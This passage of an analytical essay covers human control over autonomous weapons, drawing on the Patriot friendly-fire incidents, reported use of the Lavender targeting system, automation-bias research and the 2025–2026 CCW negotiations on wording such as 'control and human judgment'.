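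While the drone searches, the operator supervises. He sees the vehicle that the software has labelled as a tank, and some of the road around it, and has to decide whether to let the attack go ahead. One person may not be enough for this. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who study how people work with robots:

people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

The extra person is a safety officer, so one drone with one payload needs three people, and ten such drones need twenty-one. This is a drawback for an army that buys drones to reduce the number of people it needs. Errors go unnoticed when there are too few supervisors, but too many supervisors have trouble coordinating.

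The operator can still call off an attack, but he may have very little time. If a missile flies for ten seconds and the link has a two-second delay, he has eight seconds to notice a problem, judge it and send the command. He may also lack information that people on the ground have. A sergeant at the roadblock who has just let an ambulance through knows more about the danger than anyone at the screen, but she cannot stop the attack unless she can reach the operator.

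After the attack, somebody has to find out what the missiles hit. Ekelhof (2018) points out in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that civilian harm may not be apparent from the air, and finding it can require people on the ground. If the drone hit the wrong thing, Miller says, the commander must report it and the army must investigate, probably at a high level where it has the technical experts. A commander who skips this and keeps using the weapon may be criminally liable.

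Miller also argues that an error is unforeseeable only the first time, but that depends on what counts as the same error. If the drone hits a combine harvester in June and a cement mixer in July, the commander can argue that the second error was unforeseeable too. To test that claim, investigators would have to know why the software labelled each vehicle as a tank. Miller accepts that if they can't find out, commanders will have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

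### Control spread over a military organisation

Ekelhof, a legal scholar, spoke to more than fifty military practitioners and sat in on targeting courses and exercises. She thinks the debate about autonomous weapons focuses on the wrong moment. NATO's targeting process has six phases, and the cycle of finding, tracking and engaging a target takes place in the fifth.

Much of the target selection happens in offices before an attack. The North Atlantic Council, where NATO's member states sit, approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences. A joint force commander turns the political aims into military objectives. Analysts then study how the enemy's systems depend on one another, which can take months, and check whether the intelligence on each target is correct. Other staff check whether the target is lawful, whether it serves the objectives and what political risks it carries. A board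 that includes legal advisers reviews the results, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends each target. Planners choose a weapon only after the commander has approved the target, and they estimate the civilian harm. The commander then gives final approval, and a unit receives the task.

Ekelhof reports an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of this work. She therefore wants people to study autonomous *targeting* as well as autonomous weapons. Software that sorts intelligence could weaken human control even if a pilot drops the bomb, or strengthen it by giving the staff better information. In a post for the ICRC the same year, she complained that discussions of human control are too narrow. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law goes further and treats human control as the whole set of structures that people create to manage war.

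This account of how NATO attacks an airfield is convincing, but it applies less well to the tanks, which nobody could have studied for months at that spot on the road. Ekelhof warns that NATO could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks of a surprise war, and she excludes weapons used in self-defence from her analysis because they involve no elaborate targeting process. The layers of control are therefore likely to be weakest in the fast, improvised fighting for which armies most want autonomous weapons.

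Spreading control across many people can also leave nobody responsible, because each can point to their own small part, as Amoroso and Tamburrini warned. Suppose a family drives onto the road from the unmapped farm track and the drone destroys their van. The analyst used the best map she had, the lawyers approved the drone for roads, the testers reported the error rate honestly, and the operator saw a blurred shape that the software had labelled a tank. Boulanin and colleagues also warn that dividing up the roles can weaken control instead of strengthening it.

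Miller would apply command responsibility, the doctrine that makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to act. The investigators could then start with the commander, who drew the area and placed the roadblocks. But a drone can't commit a crime, and if none of the people did either, Miller has to extend the doctrine to cover an accident.

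A better answer is to spread the work but keep the final judgement with one person. Boulanin and colleagues insist that involvement in earlier stages can't replace control by the people who use the weapon in a specific attack. Ekelhof's own description includes such a person, the commander who approves every target on NATO's list. For the tanks, somebody would have to see the map, the error rate and the traffic estimate together, and have the authority to refuse the attack.

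### Instructions fixed before deployment

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that commanders write this judgement down. She bases this on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. An *advance control directive* would state what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene. She intends it for systems that act too fast for people to follow, systems that do almost nothing for weeks, and groups of systems too large to watch.

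The commander would first work through the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow down the simulation for a system that reacts in milliseconds and speed it up for a long underwater patrol, so that she could consider each choice at human speed. The directive would then describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, the legal framework and the risks she accepts. It would also cover safety, damaged equipment and record-keeping. Most usefully, it would divide responsibility for the system's functions between her and the manufacturer. She might limit the anti-tank drone to attacking tanks on one stretch of road until 05:00, forbid attacks in fog, and accept responsibility for the choice of road.

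Her signature, like a patient's consent, counts only if she was properly informed. If someone had hidden the drone's error rate from her, Devitt would not regard the directive as her own decision.

Devitt reports a wealth of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation can cover every possible change. She hopes that machines will be easier, since people can restrict their functions and they won't depart from what the commander authorised. That strictness is also a weakness, because the drone's software only compares sensor readings with listed conditions, whereas a doctor can notice that a directive doesn't fit her patient. If the crews have abandoned their tanks and villagers are climbing on them, the drone will still detect tanks on the right road before 05:00.

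One remedy is to program the drone to hold fire in any situation the directive doesn't cover, which works if the software can recognise that a situation is new. A decoy is dangerous because it looks like a familiar case, and Devitt concedes that getting AI to recognise when its own readings are untrustworthy may be intractable. Doing nothing by default can also cause harm. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should help a stranded boat if this would reveal its position. If the directive doesn't mention stranded boats, the vessel won't help, even though nobody decided that it shouldn't.

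### When the link goes down

Suppose the enemy jams the drone's link to its operator at 04:25. The drone has destroyed one tank and has three missiles left, and two more tanks are coming down the road.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes a rule in the 2012 version of the American directive that a weapon unable to complete an engagement as its operators intended should request further input or end the engagement. It can't request input if its communications link is down. The same directive, as Miller quotes it, forbids semi-autonomous weapons that lose communications from selecting new targets on their own. For other autonomous weapons, Miller wants the commander to choose beforehand between continuing and holding fire. A weapon could also return to base, which UNIDIR's researchers described as fairly typical of military drones.

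| If the link fails | Military cost | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop attacking, then circle, land or self-destruct | The tanks get through, and the enemy may capture the drone | Low for the attack itself, but wreckage or live missiles may land on someone |
| Return to base | The tanks get through, and the enemy may follow the drone home | Low, though an armed aircraft flies over people with nobody watching |
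| Continue within preset limits | Lowest, unless friendly troops enter the area | Highest, because nobody can call off an attack |

A ground robot that has to stop when its control link is jammed can simply switch off its gun and wait, but an aircraft has to come down somewhere. The larger problem with stopping is that a jammer becomes a cheap defence against every drone of the same type, so the army will be tempted to change the setting after the first few failures. Returning has the same drawback, but it saves the drone and its missiles for another attempt. It also relies on navigation, which the enemy may be jamming too.

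The legal risk of continuing an attack after losing the link is easy to underestimate. The duty to cancel an attack applies when it *becomes apparent* that something is wrong, and an operator with a blank screen can't see that. But a commander who knew that the enemy had jammers should have planned for jamming before the launch, so she can't assume that it relieved her of the duty. Miller says that if a weapon has no protection against jamming and can't follow instructions for a lost link, commanders will probably have to plan as though nobody would supervise it.

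She can therefore ask whether she would have launched at 04:10 if she had known that the link would fail fifteen minutes later. She might reasonably say yes for a remote road with troops at both ends, but she would have to say no near the towns, where she had counted on the operator to catch mistakes. Whether preset limits like these amount to meaningful control remains disputed, as the argument between Wood and his critics showed. The roadblocks have one advantage over supervision here, because they don't depend on the drone's link and the troops can still stop a bus after it fails, even though they can't stop the drone.

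The commander can also reduce the risk by letting the drone continue for only a short time. Suppose one civilian vehicle gets past the roadblocks every two hours on average. The chance that at least one enters the area is about 25 per cent over the remaining 35 minutes, but about 4 per cent over five minutes. She could let the drone finish an attack that the operator was already watching, search for another five minutes, and then return. This would probably mean giving up one of the two tanks.

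An enemy who learns what the drones are set to do when they lose their link can exploit it. If they return, he can stop the attack by jamming the link. If they continue, he can park plywood tanks along the road and start jamming when the drones arrive, so that an operator who has spotted the decoys can't call off the attack.

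## When a person approves an attack without controlling it

Most of the measures described so far depend at some point on a person who reviews a proposed target and approves the attack. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that this approval can be a formality. An army can cite it as proof of human control even if the person never changes what happens.

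To have control over an attack she approves, an officer needs time to examine the target and some information that does not come from the system she is checking. If the software labels a truck as a launcher and she sees only that label on a map, an extra ten minutes won't help her. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, an opinion piece, warns that oversight may be illusory when a person relies on the same inputs as the machine. She also has to understand which mistakes the system tends to make, such as confusing cranes with launchers. Finally, she must be free to refuse. An officer who has to justify every refusal in writing, but none of her approvals, will probably approve most attacks.

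In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) set similar conditions after studying air defence. Armed forces have been automating air defence for decades, so its accidents provide evidence not yet available from newer weapons.

### The Tornado

Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system that the US Army first fielded in 1984. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, worked with it on and off for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

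The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot crew shot down a British jet in the first days of the Iraq war. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait while the crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the second Tornado began its descent, the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a symbol on the crew's display indicated that it was coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic signal requesting identification and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

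The British inquiry found that the Tornado's identification system had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery might still have recognised the aircraft by a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider air picture. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were also too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq was known to have.

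If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The crew followed the rules of engagement. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and that nobody was disciplined.

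The crew checked for a reply before firing, but this added almost no new evidence, because the computer had already used the missing reply as one of the features for classifying the object as hostile. The crew also weren't entirely free to refuse, because if the classification was right, holding fire meant that a missile would hit their own radar.

More time might not have been enough without better information. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the Tornado was destroyed three minutes after it was classified, a period that could include the missile's flight. Even with all three minutes to think, the crew would have seen the same symbol, unless the Tornado's change of course had altered it.

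### An order that fired a missile

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until someone made it ready.

The arrangement failed in the second accident, which Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* dates to 2 April. Electromagnetic interference made a Patriot radar report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare for a shot, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Near where the ballistic missile should have been, the interceptor switched on its seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and hit it, killing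 the pilot.

The director supplied the one human action the system still needed, either because he didn't know what it would do or because he forgot in the rush, so nobody approved this attack in any ordinary sense. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight, since it thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He is probably right about the blame, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Still, if the board was right about the evidence, a working abort command and grounds for using it were not enough to prevent the attack.

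The extra safeguard made the system harder to understand. A human step adds control only if the person taking it knows which machine state it will trigger.

### How air defence got there

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected in a nuclear war would have been hostile. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and the Army introduced it with instructions not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to direct each interception. Hawley says the Army came home overconfident, then reduced its crews' training and experience. He had warned about all this in a 1992 paper.

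Hawley is not a neutral judge of his own warning, but other reviewers reached compatible conclusions. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The board thought this would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for Iraq, and it called for more operator involvement. An Army briefing from July 2003 went further. It recommended running Patriot manually and avoiding "autonomous fire units", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). In air defence, "autonomous" usually describes a battery cut off from its headquarters, as the one that shot down the Tornado was, not a weapon that chooses targets.

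Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They conclude that human control has become "meaningless" in two ways. The systems are too fast and the tasks too complex for operators to deliberate properly, and operators have less to decide each time armed forces automate another function. Their remaining role is both minimal and impossibly demanding. An American general described it to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Operators do nothing for most of a shift, then have seconds to notice that a computer that is nearly always right has made a mistake.

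Bode and Watts also argue that armed forces have come to treat this role as normal without debating it, and that diplomats may end up writing the existing practice into a treaty. The warning is serious because governments often cite air defence as an example of acceptable automation. But they chose their four cases because something had gone wrong, so we can't infer from them how often supervision fails. Patriot crews also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

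### Why most alerts can be false

An accurate system can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm, as with the drone that searched 400 square kilometres. Suppose a recogniser examines 1,000 objects, 20 of which are lawful targets, and correctly classifies 95 per cent of the targets and 95 per cent of the non-targets. It would flag 19 targets and 49 non-targets, so 49 of its 68 alarms would be false.

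- Of the 20 lawful targets, it flags 19.
- Of the 980 other objects, it wrongly flags 49.
- The share of correct alerts is 19 ÷ (19 + 49) ≈ 28 per cent.

How many of the resulting attacks are lawful then depends mainly on the reviewer. The table assumes that she approves all 19 real targets.

| Share of false alerts she rejects | False alerts she approves | Share of approved attacks on real targets |
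|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 28% |
| Half | 24.5 | 44% |
| 90% | 4.9 | 79% |
| 98% | 1 | 95% |

If the army wants 95 per cent of its attacks to hit lawful targets, she may let through only one of the 49 false alerts. She therefore has to be better than the recogniser at spotting non-targets, among the very objects it misidentified, and she is unlikely to manage this from the same image. Checking all 68 alerts would also take her 23 minutes at 20 seconds each, or nearly six hours at five minutes each.

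The imbalance over Iraq was far greater than 1 in 50. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. With some 60 Patriot fire units in the field, batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Patriot shot down only two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. But Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft.

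### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham of Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. +972 Magazine attributes the claims to six Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) notes that the officers are unnamed and that it could not verify their claims.

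The officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt the list early in the war without checking why the system had marked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source said staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male. They reportedly knew that Lavender made errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

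Ynetnews reports that the 10 per cent error rate came from a random sample that the intelligence unit checked before the army approved wide use of the system. The rate presumably refers to the people Lavender marked rather than everyone it scored. If Lavender had been wrong about a tenth of Gaza's roughly two million people, it would have marked nearly 200,000 civilians, several times the number of people reportedly on the list. If the error rate applied to all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 of them were not militants even by the army's own definition.

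At 20 seconds per target, one analyst could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour per target, it would take 18,500 hours. But what the officers checked is a bigger problem than how quickly they did it. Confirming that a target is male would remove a woman from the list, but not a male civil defence worker or a man with the same name as a militant. The officers may also have had little freedom to refuse, since one of them described constant pressure to supply more targets.

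In a reply to *The Guardian*, published on its website, the Israeli military denies using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the likely civilian harm from each strike. It also denies having had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

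The two accounts of the human review are fairly easy to reconcile, because the military is mostly describing its rules and the officers are describing what they say people did. A directive can require an independent check, but the check may still take only 20 seconds if nobody enforces the directive. However, the accounts contradict each other about what the software does. A later NZ Herald report supports the officers on this point, describing Lavender as predicting membership of a militant group with a percentage score. The same report says an analyst vets recommendations and a senior officer then places them in the target bank, but it does not say how long the vetting takes.

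Only the military's own records could settle the matter. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. If that is right, an analyst who checks a name against the same data will tend to confirm the tool's mistake.

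### Do people follow the machine?

Researchers have documented automation bias for decades. Bode reports that it grows under pressure and stress, which are normal in war. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. Mary Cummings, who studies how people work with automation, has written about moral buffering, in which a person feels less responsible for a decision because a machine stands between them and the result.

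An Australian experiment found less deference than this research suggests. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each cadet played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remote-controlled weapon. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared carrying a gun or something harmless, such as a phone or camera. They could shoot by clicking the mouse, but only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

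The researchers made 24 versions of the clips. Some had no labels, while others had boxes and labels like those of real object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. If the cadets trusted the software, correct labels should have improved their decisions and wrong ones should have made them worse. Neither effect was statistically significant, in sharp or blurry footage.

The object the stranger carried mattered much more. In one series of clips, the cadets were far more likely to decide correctly when the person held a rifle than when it was a camera. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logit model, the usual kind for such data, they imply a correct decision about 93 per cent of the time for the rifle and only 29 per cent for the camera in the sharper footage. The wrong decision in the camera clips was to shoot. Accurate labels could therefore have prevented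 many mistakes, but they made no measurable difference.

With only 81 participants, the study has wide margins of error. In the same sharper footage, a correct label could have raised the chance of a right decision from 50 to roughly 60 per cent without the study detecting it. The researchers had also told the cadets that labels could be wrong, so the cadets may have ignored them altogether. The study also did not test how the cadets would decide under fire.

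The cadets could also see the stranger, whereas the Patriot crew saw only a symbol. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool. If so, automation bias should be strongest when the operator can see the target only through the system, and a live video feed may protect her better than a warning about error rates. The experiment didn't test this, since every cadet had the video. A follow-up could show some cadets only the labels on a map and give them the same 20 seconds.

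### Distrust

Ignoring correct alerts can also kill people. If 72 per cent of a recogniser's alerts are false, a reviewer may start rejecting every alert after a long morning of false alarms. She would be right 72 per cent of the time but miss all 19 real targets. For a gun crew protecting a town from missiles, one missed target could be worse than several wasted shots.

Hawley calls this under-trust. He supports a high level of automation against a large volley of ballistic missiles, because the volley would overwhelm operators who insisted on handling each missile themselves. Soldiers who micromanage a robot that could navigate on its own make a milder version of the same mistake.

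Organisations can lose trust in a weapon too. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get permission, so in Hawley's view the order removed Patriot from combat. The order did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Within two weeks, trust in Patriot had gone from too high to too low, though its software and its crews' skills had hardly changed.

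How much operators should trust a system depends on the situation. A Patriot crew should trust a ballistic-missile track more during a heavy attack than on a night when hundreds of friendly aircraft are coming home, even if the symbol on the screen looks the same.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Training is the most common proposal. After 2003 the US Army began teaching Patriot crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications, and it added incidents like those in Iraq to the exercises. But Hawley reports that the Army did not lengthen the training much, and that similar incidents still occurred in later tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. Crews seem to have learned the known accidents better than how to question the system in general. Hawley wants longer training with difficult cases, and crews who stay in the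 job long enough to become experts. His proposal is plausible, but he bases it on experience and earlier research and reports no trial comparing the two kinds of training. Bode and Watts consider rigorous training necessary but "not a panacea".

Warning users about errors takes less effort. The Australian cadets received a warning and showed no sign of over-reliance, but the experiment had no group without one, so it is unclear whether the warning was the reason.

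There is also little evidence that better interfaces would give operators more control. The Defense Science Board asked for new displays and software for this purpose, but its public summary doesn't describe a test of any. Hawley says that most design guidance in this field is rules of thumb, so engineers have to try prototypes on expert operators. The Pentagon usually leaves such trials until a system is nearly finished, when it is too late to change much.

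A reviewer with 23 minutes for 68 alerts can't study each one, so her workload needs a limit. It is harder to decide what to do with the alerts she has no time for. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff expect software to produce thousands of possible targets within seconds in a large war. They propose a controller that sends doubtful detections to an analyst and, if the commander accepts the risk, lets high-confidence ones skip that check. A person would still authorise every attack.

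This would be a sensible way to save the analysts' time for cases where the software is unsure. But a good decoy, like the cardboard wheels in Devitt's example, would also get a high confidence score. It would go straight to the last officer in the chain, who would have thousands of other targets to authorise. Lowrance and colleagues suggest spreading that work over more officers. Their paper presents a design, so it doesn't show how well those officers would catch decoys that no analyst had checked.

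Independent information is the best-supported remedy, although the evidence comes from accident investigations, not experiments. The British inquiry concluded that a single reply from the Tornado's encrypted identification system would have prevented the attack. It led to recommendations for a cockpit warning whenever the system fails and a check of every aircraft's replies after take-off. The Defense Science Board also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, which, like the other measures, would not require a tired operator to be more vigilant.

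Identification systems need somebody to maintain them. The board noted that the identification system had already performed poorly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. On 1 March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s, whose crews survived. When New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) appeared four days later, reports disagreed about whether a Patriot battery or a Kuwaiti fighter jet had fired, and neither government had explained why the identification systems had not prevented the shootdowns.

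## What governments have agreed and what they still dispute

An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target and approves nearly all of them would satisfy a rule that a person must approve every attack. Most governments say they want more than that, but they have disagreed for over a decade about how to word the requirement. In September 2026 the CCW's expert group settled on "control and human judgment". Hours before the group adopted its report, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase set no new legal standard.

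### What each wording would require

Article 36 originally used *meaningful human control* to mean control over individual attacks. A state that accepted the term in that sense would have to give up any weapon that starts new attacks without a human judging each one.

US policy requires the Pentagon to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but lets the Pentagon decide what levels are appropriate. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) gives the example of a system that shoots down drones during a heavy attack, which may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition over a city.

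The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the UN expert group's draft of 18 December, combined the two ideas by calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A state could adjust the amount of control to the mission, as Washington wants, but it would still have to show that a person had some control.

The table applies the wordings to the radar munition that searches a coastal strip for two and a half hours. The munition has no link to its user, and there is a town inside the strip. The verdicts are interpretations, and a government's lawyers could contest any of them.

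| Wording | What a state would have to do | The radar munition |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control over individual attacks | Have a person judge each attack | Probably forbidden near the town |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Design and use weapons so that people can exercise the judgement the state considers appropriate | Allowed, if officials approve the weapon and the commander takes care |
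| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Match the control to the place and the mission | Probably allowed over open sea, doubtful near the town |
| Control and human judgment | Existing duties only, in Türkiye's view; more than that, in the view of many others | Disputed |

Heather Roff, who wrote the 2016 briefing on meaningful human control with Richard Moyes of Article 36, thinks the first two wordings mean the same thing. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, she argues that "control" means the processes and rules by which people authorise force and delegate tasks. She says it never meant physical control, which nobody has over an arrow once it has left the bow. American doctrine already has such rules. It distinguishes positive control, which ensures that units carry out authorised orders, from negative control, which prevents unauthorised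 use. The Pentagon's law of war manual, like advocates of meaningful human control, places the duties of distinction and proportionality on people rather than weapons.

Roff is probably right that a careful army would behave much the same under either phrase, but the choice of phrase matters with a careless one. Under the American wording, the department that wants the weapon also decides how much judgement is appropriate. Article 36's wording ties control to each attack, which gives outsiders at least some basis for objecting. Roff also reports that Moyes privately called his phrase a "political concept", meant to get states to discuss a ban. That helps explain why Washington has never treated it as equivalent to its own.

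### Why Washington resists the word "control"

The United States objects mainly on legal grounds. Humanitarian law requires people to make judgements about distinction, proportionality and precautions, but American delegates say it does not require human control over a machine. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a Reaching Critical Will newsletter that follows the talks, reports that the United States complained in 2025 that the UN draft's phrase was new and that states interpreted it differently. The United States thought combining control and judgement in a single standard left even more room for different interpretations. It wanted the group to spell out what existing law requires and list practical measures for complying with it.

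A fixed standard of control could also exclude a weapon that would harm fewer civilians than the alternatives. The United States (2020) said in its statement on policy options, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, that the technology can help armies comply with the law. UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 also recognises that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances.

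In March 2026 the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Pakistan's delegate said at the group's final session that this kind of wording would leave out capacity, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript of the session. The delegate distinguished capacity, which is an ability to act, from care, which is a standard of conduct. A commander who reads every report before she launches the radar munition has taken care, but she still can't stop the munition if a ceasefire begins an hour later.

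By September the positions were closer. Pakistan's delegate recalled that the United States had that morning proposed language under which people give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using the weapon. The United States would evidently accept the word "control" if it included limits set before launch.

### Directive 3000.09 as a rule

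For its own armed forces, the United States requires realistic testing and legal review of autonomous weapons under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. Most of these weapons also need approval from senior officials twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development begins. Before units receive it, it needs a second approval, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. Among other things, the officials check that the weapon is designed to complete its attacks within the time and area its users intended, and to stop or ask for instructions if it can't.

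Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles and select only objects, not people, as targets. The deputy secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

The exemptions follow the directive's categories, so they share the same weaknesses. A new radar munition of the kind described above would need both approvals, but the drone that searches for rocket launchers, with an operator approving each vehicle, would be exempt as long as it had no mode for attacking without her approval. The exemption would apply even on the drone's second mission, when most of the targets it proposed were wrong.

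The Pentagon can also change the directive on its own, and the update the White House ordered in 2026 may already have changed the approval requirements. The Lieber Institute post, published on 4 May, still treated the 2023 version as the basis of American policy. According to the post, commanders and operators must in practice be able to intervene and override the system when necessary. This seems to overstate the requirement, because the directive's definitions include autonomous weapons that nobody supervises.

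Who sets the limits was also at issue when the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, disagreed about contractual restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Lieber Institute reports that the Pentagon resisted additional restrictions and insisted on access for "any lawful use", and that a resulting agreement with OpenAI, a rival developer, refers to existing policy on human control. A contractual restriction normally stays until both sides agree to change it, but a reference to policy may give less protection if the Pentagon can rewrite the policy and the contract doesn't fix the version that applies. The Pentagon's position also has some merit, because a supplier that can veto a lawful use influences military decisions without answering to voters.

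### What the expert group adopted

The CCW's expert group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years under Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador. It was to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026, formally still 4 September because the chair had proposed stopping the clock. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, another automatic transcript, records the summary he gave a week later. The elements describe what an autonomous weapon is, affirm that humanitarian law applies to it, and set out related prohibitions. They also require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and include measures on risk reduction and accountability.

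The description is stricter than the American one in an important respect, because it depends on what a weapon "is capable of". In den Bosch put this on record in a United Nations session before the description was adopted without a vote. The group had considered wording based on the weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted it. A drone with a setting that lets it choose its own targets would therefore seem to count as autonomous even if its owners always intended an operator to choose. He also explained that "a specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of object and the software picks among its members, the weapon still counts as autonomous.

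Delegates spent much of the final week on the order of a few words. Earlier drafts used the phrase "human judgment and control". Israel objected that this leads people to expect ongoing control over the weapon while it operates, although people may instead exercise judgment in its design, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Israel therefore welcomed the change to "control and human judgment", which Norway called a major concession. Pakistan worried that once "human" no longer applied to "control", somebody could claim that a machine controlled itself. The British delegate liked the new order because people are only one part of the controls that an armed force uses.

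The Red Cross took a position between them. It told the group that the law requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. On this view, nobody needs to steer the radar munition, but the person who launches it must be able to foresee and limit what it will destroy. That is difficult when the radar it targets can move to a hospital.

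The chair's proposal allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine" that the attack would comply with the law, and this proviso may have mattered more than the word order. Norway and Pakistan feared that a state could make this determination before launch and then do nothing more, whatever happened afterwards. Norway pointed out that the First Additional Protocol requires constant care, so people must reassess an attack when circumstances change. Israel had the opposite concern, that the proviso might require a person to make a determination for each use. The adopted report did not end this argument. In a statement on the last day, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that no one has to keep constant, direct control, and that the elements should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

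The group also argued about a list of practical measures. Human Rights Watch (2026) especially wanted to keep two: an assurance that only a human can change a weapon's targets and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. The Red Cross insisted that every measure was necessary, though the details could vary, and noted that the draft set no maximum area or time. Canada and Israel regarded the measures as options to use where appropriate. Norway praised the chair for an introductory sentence that made them neither mandatory nor optional, but an official approving a weapon can't tell from that sentence whether she may leave a measure out.

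Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross also asked the group to restore a limit on the number of engagements. Under such a limit, a drone with four missiles might need new authorisation after the first strike. The chair's text included only the broader term "scale of operation", which a state could satisfy by limiting the area.

### What the group cut

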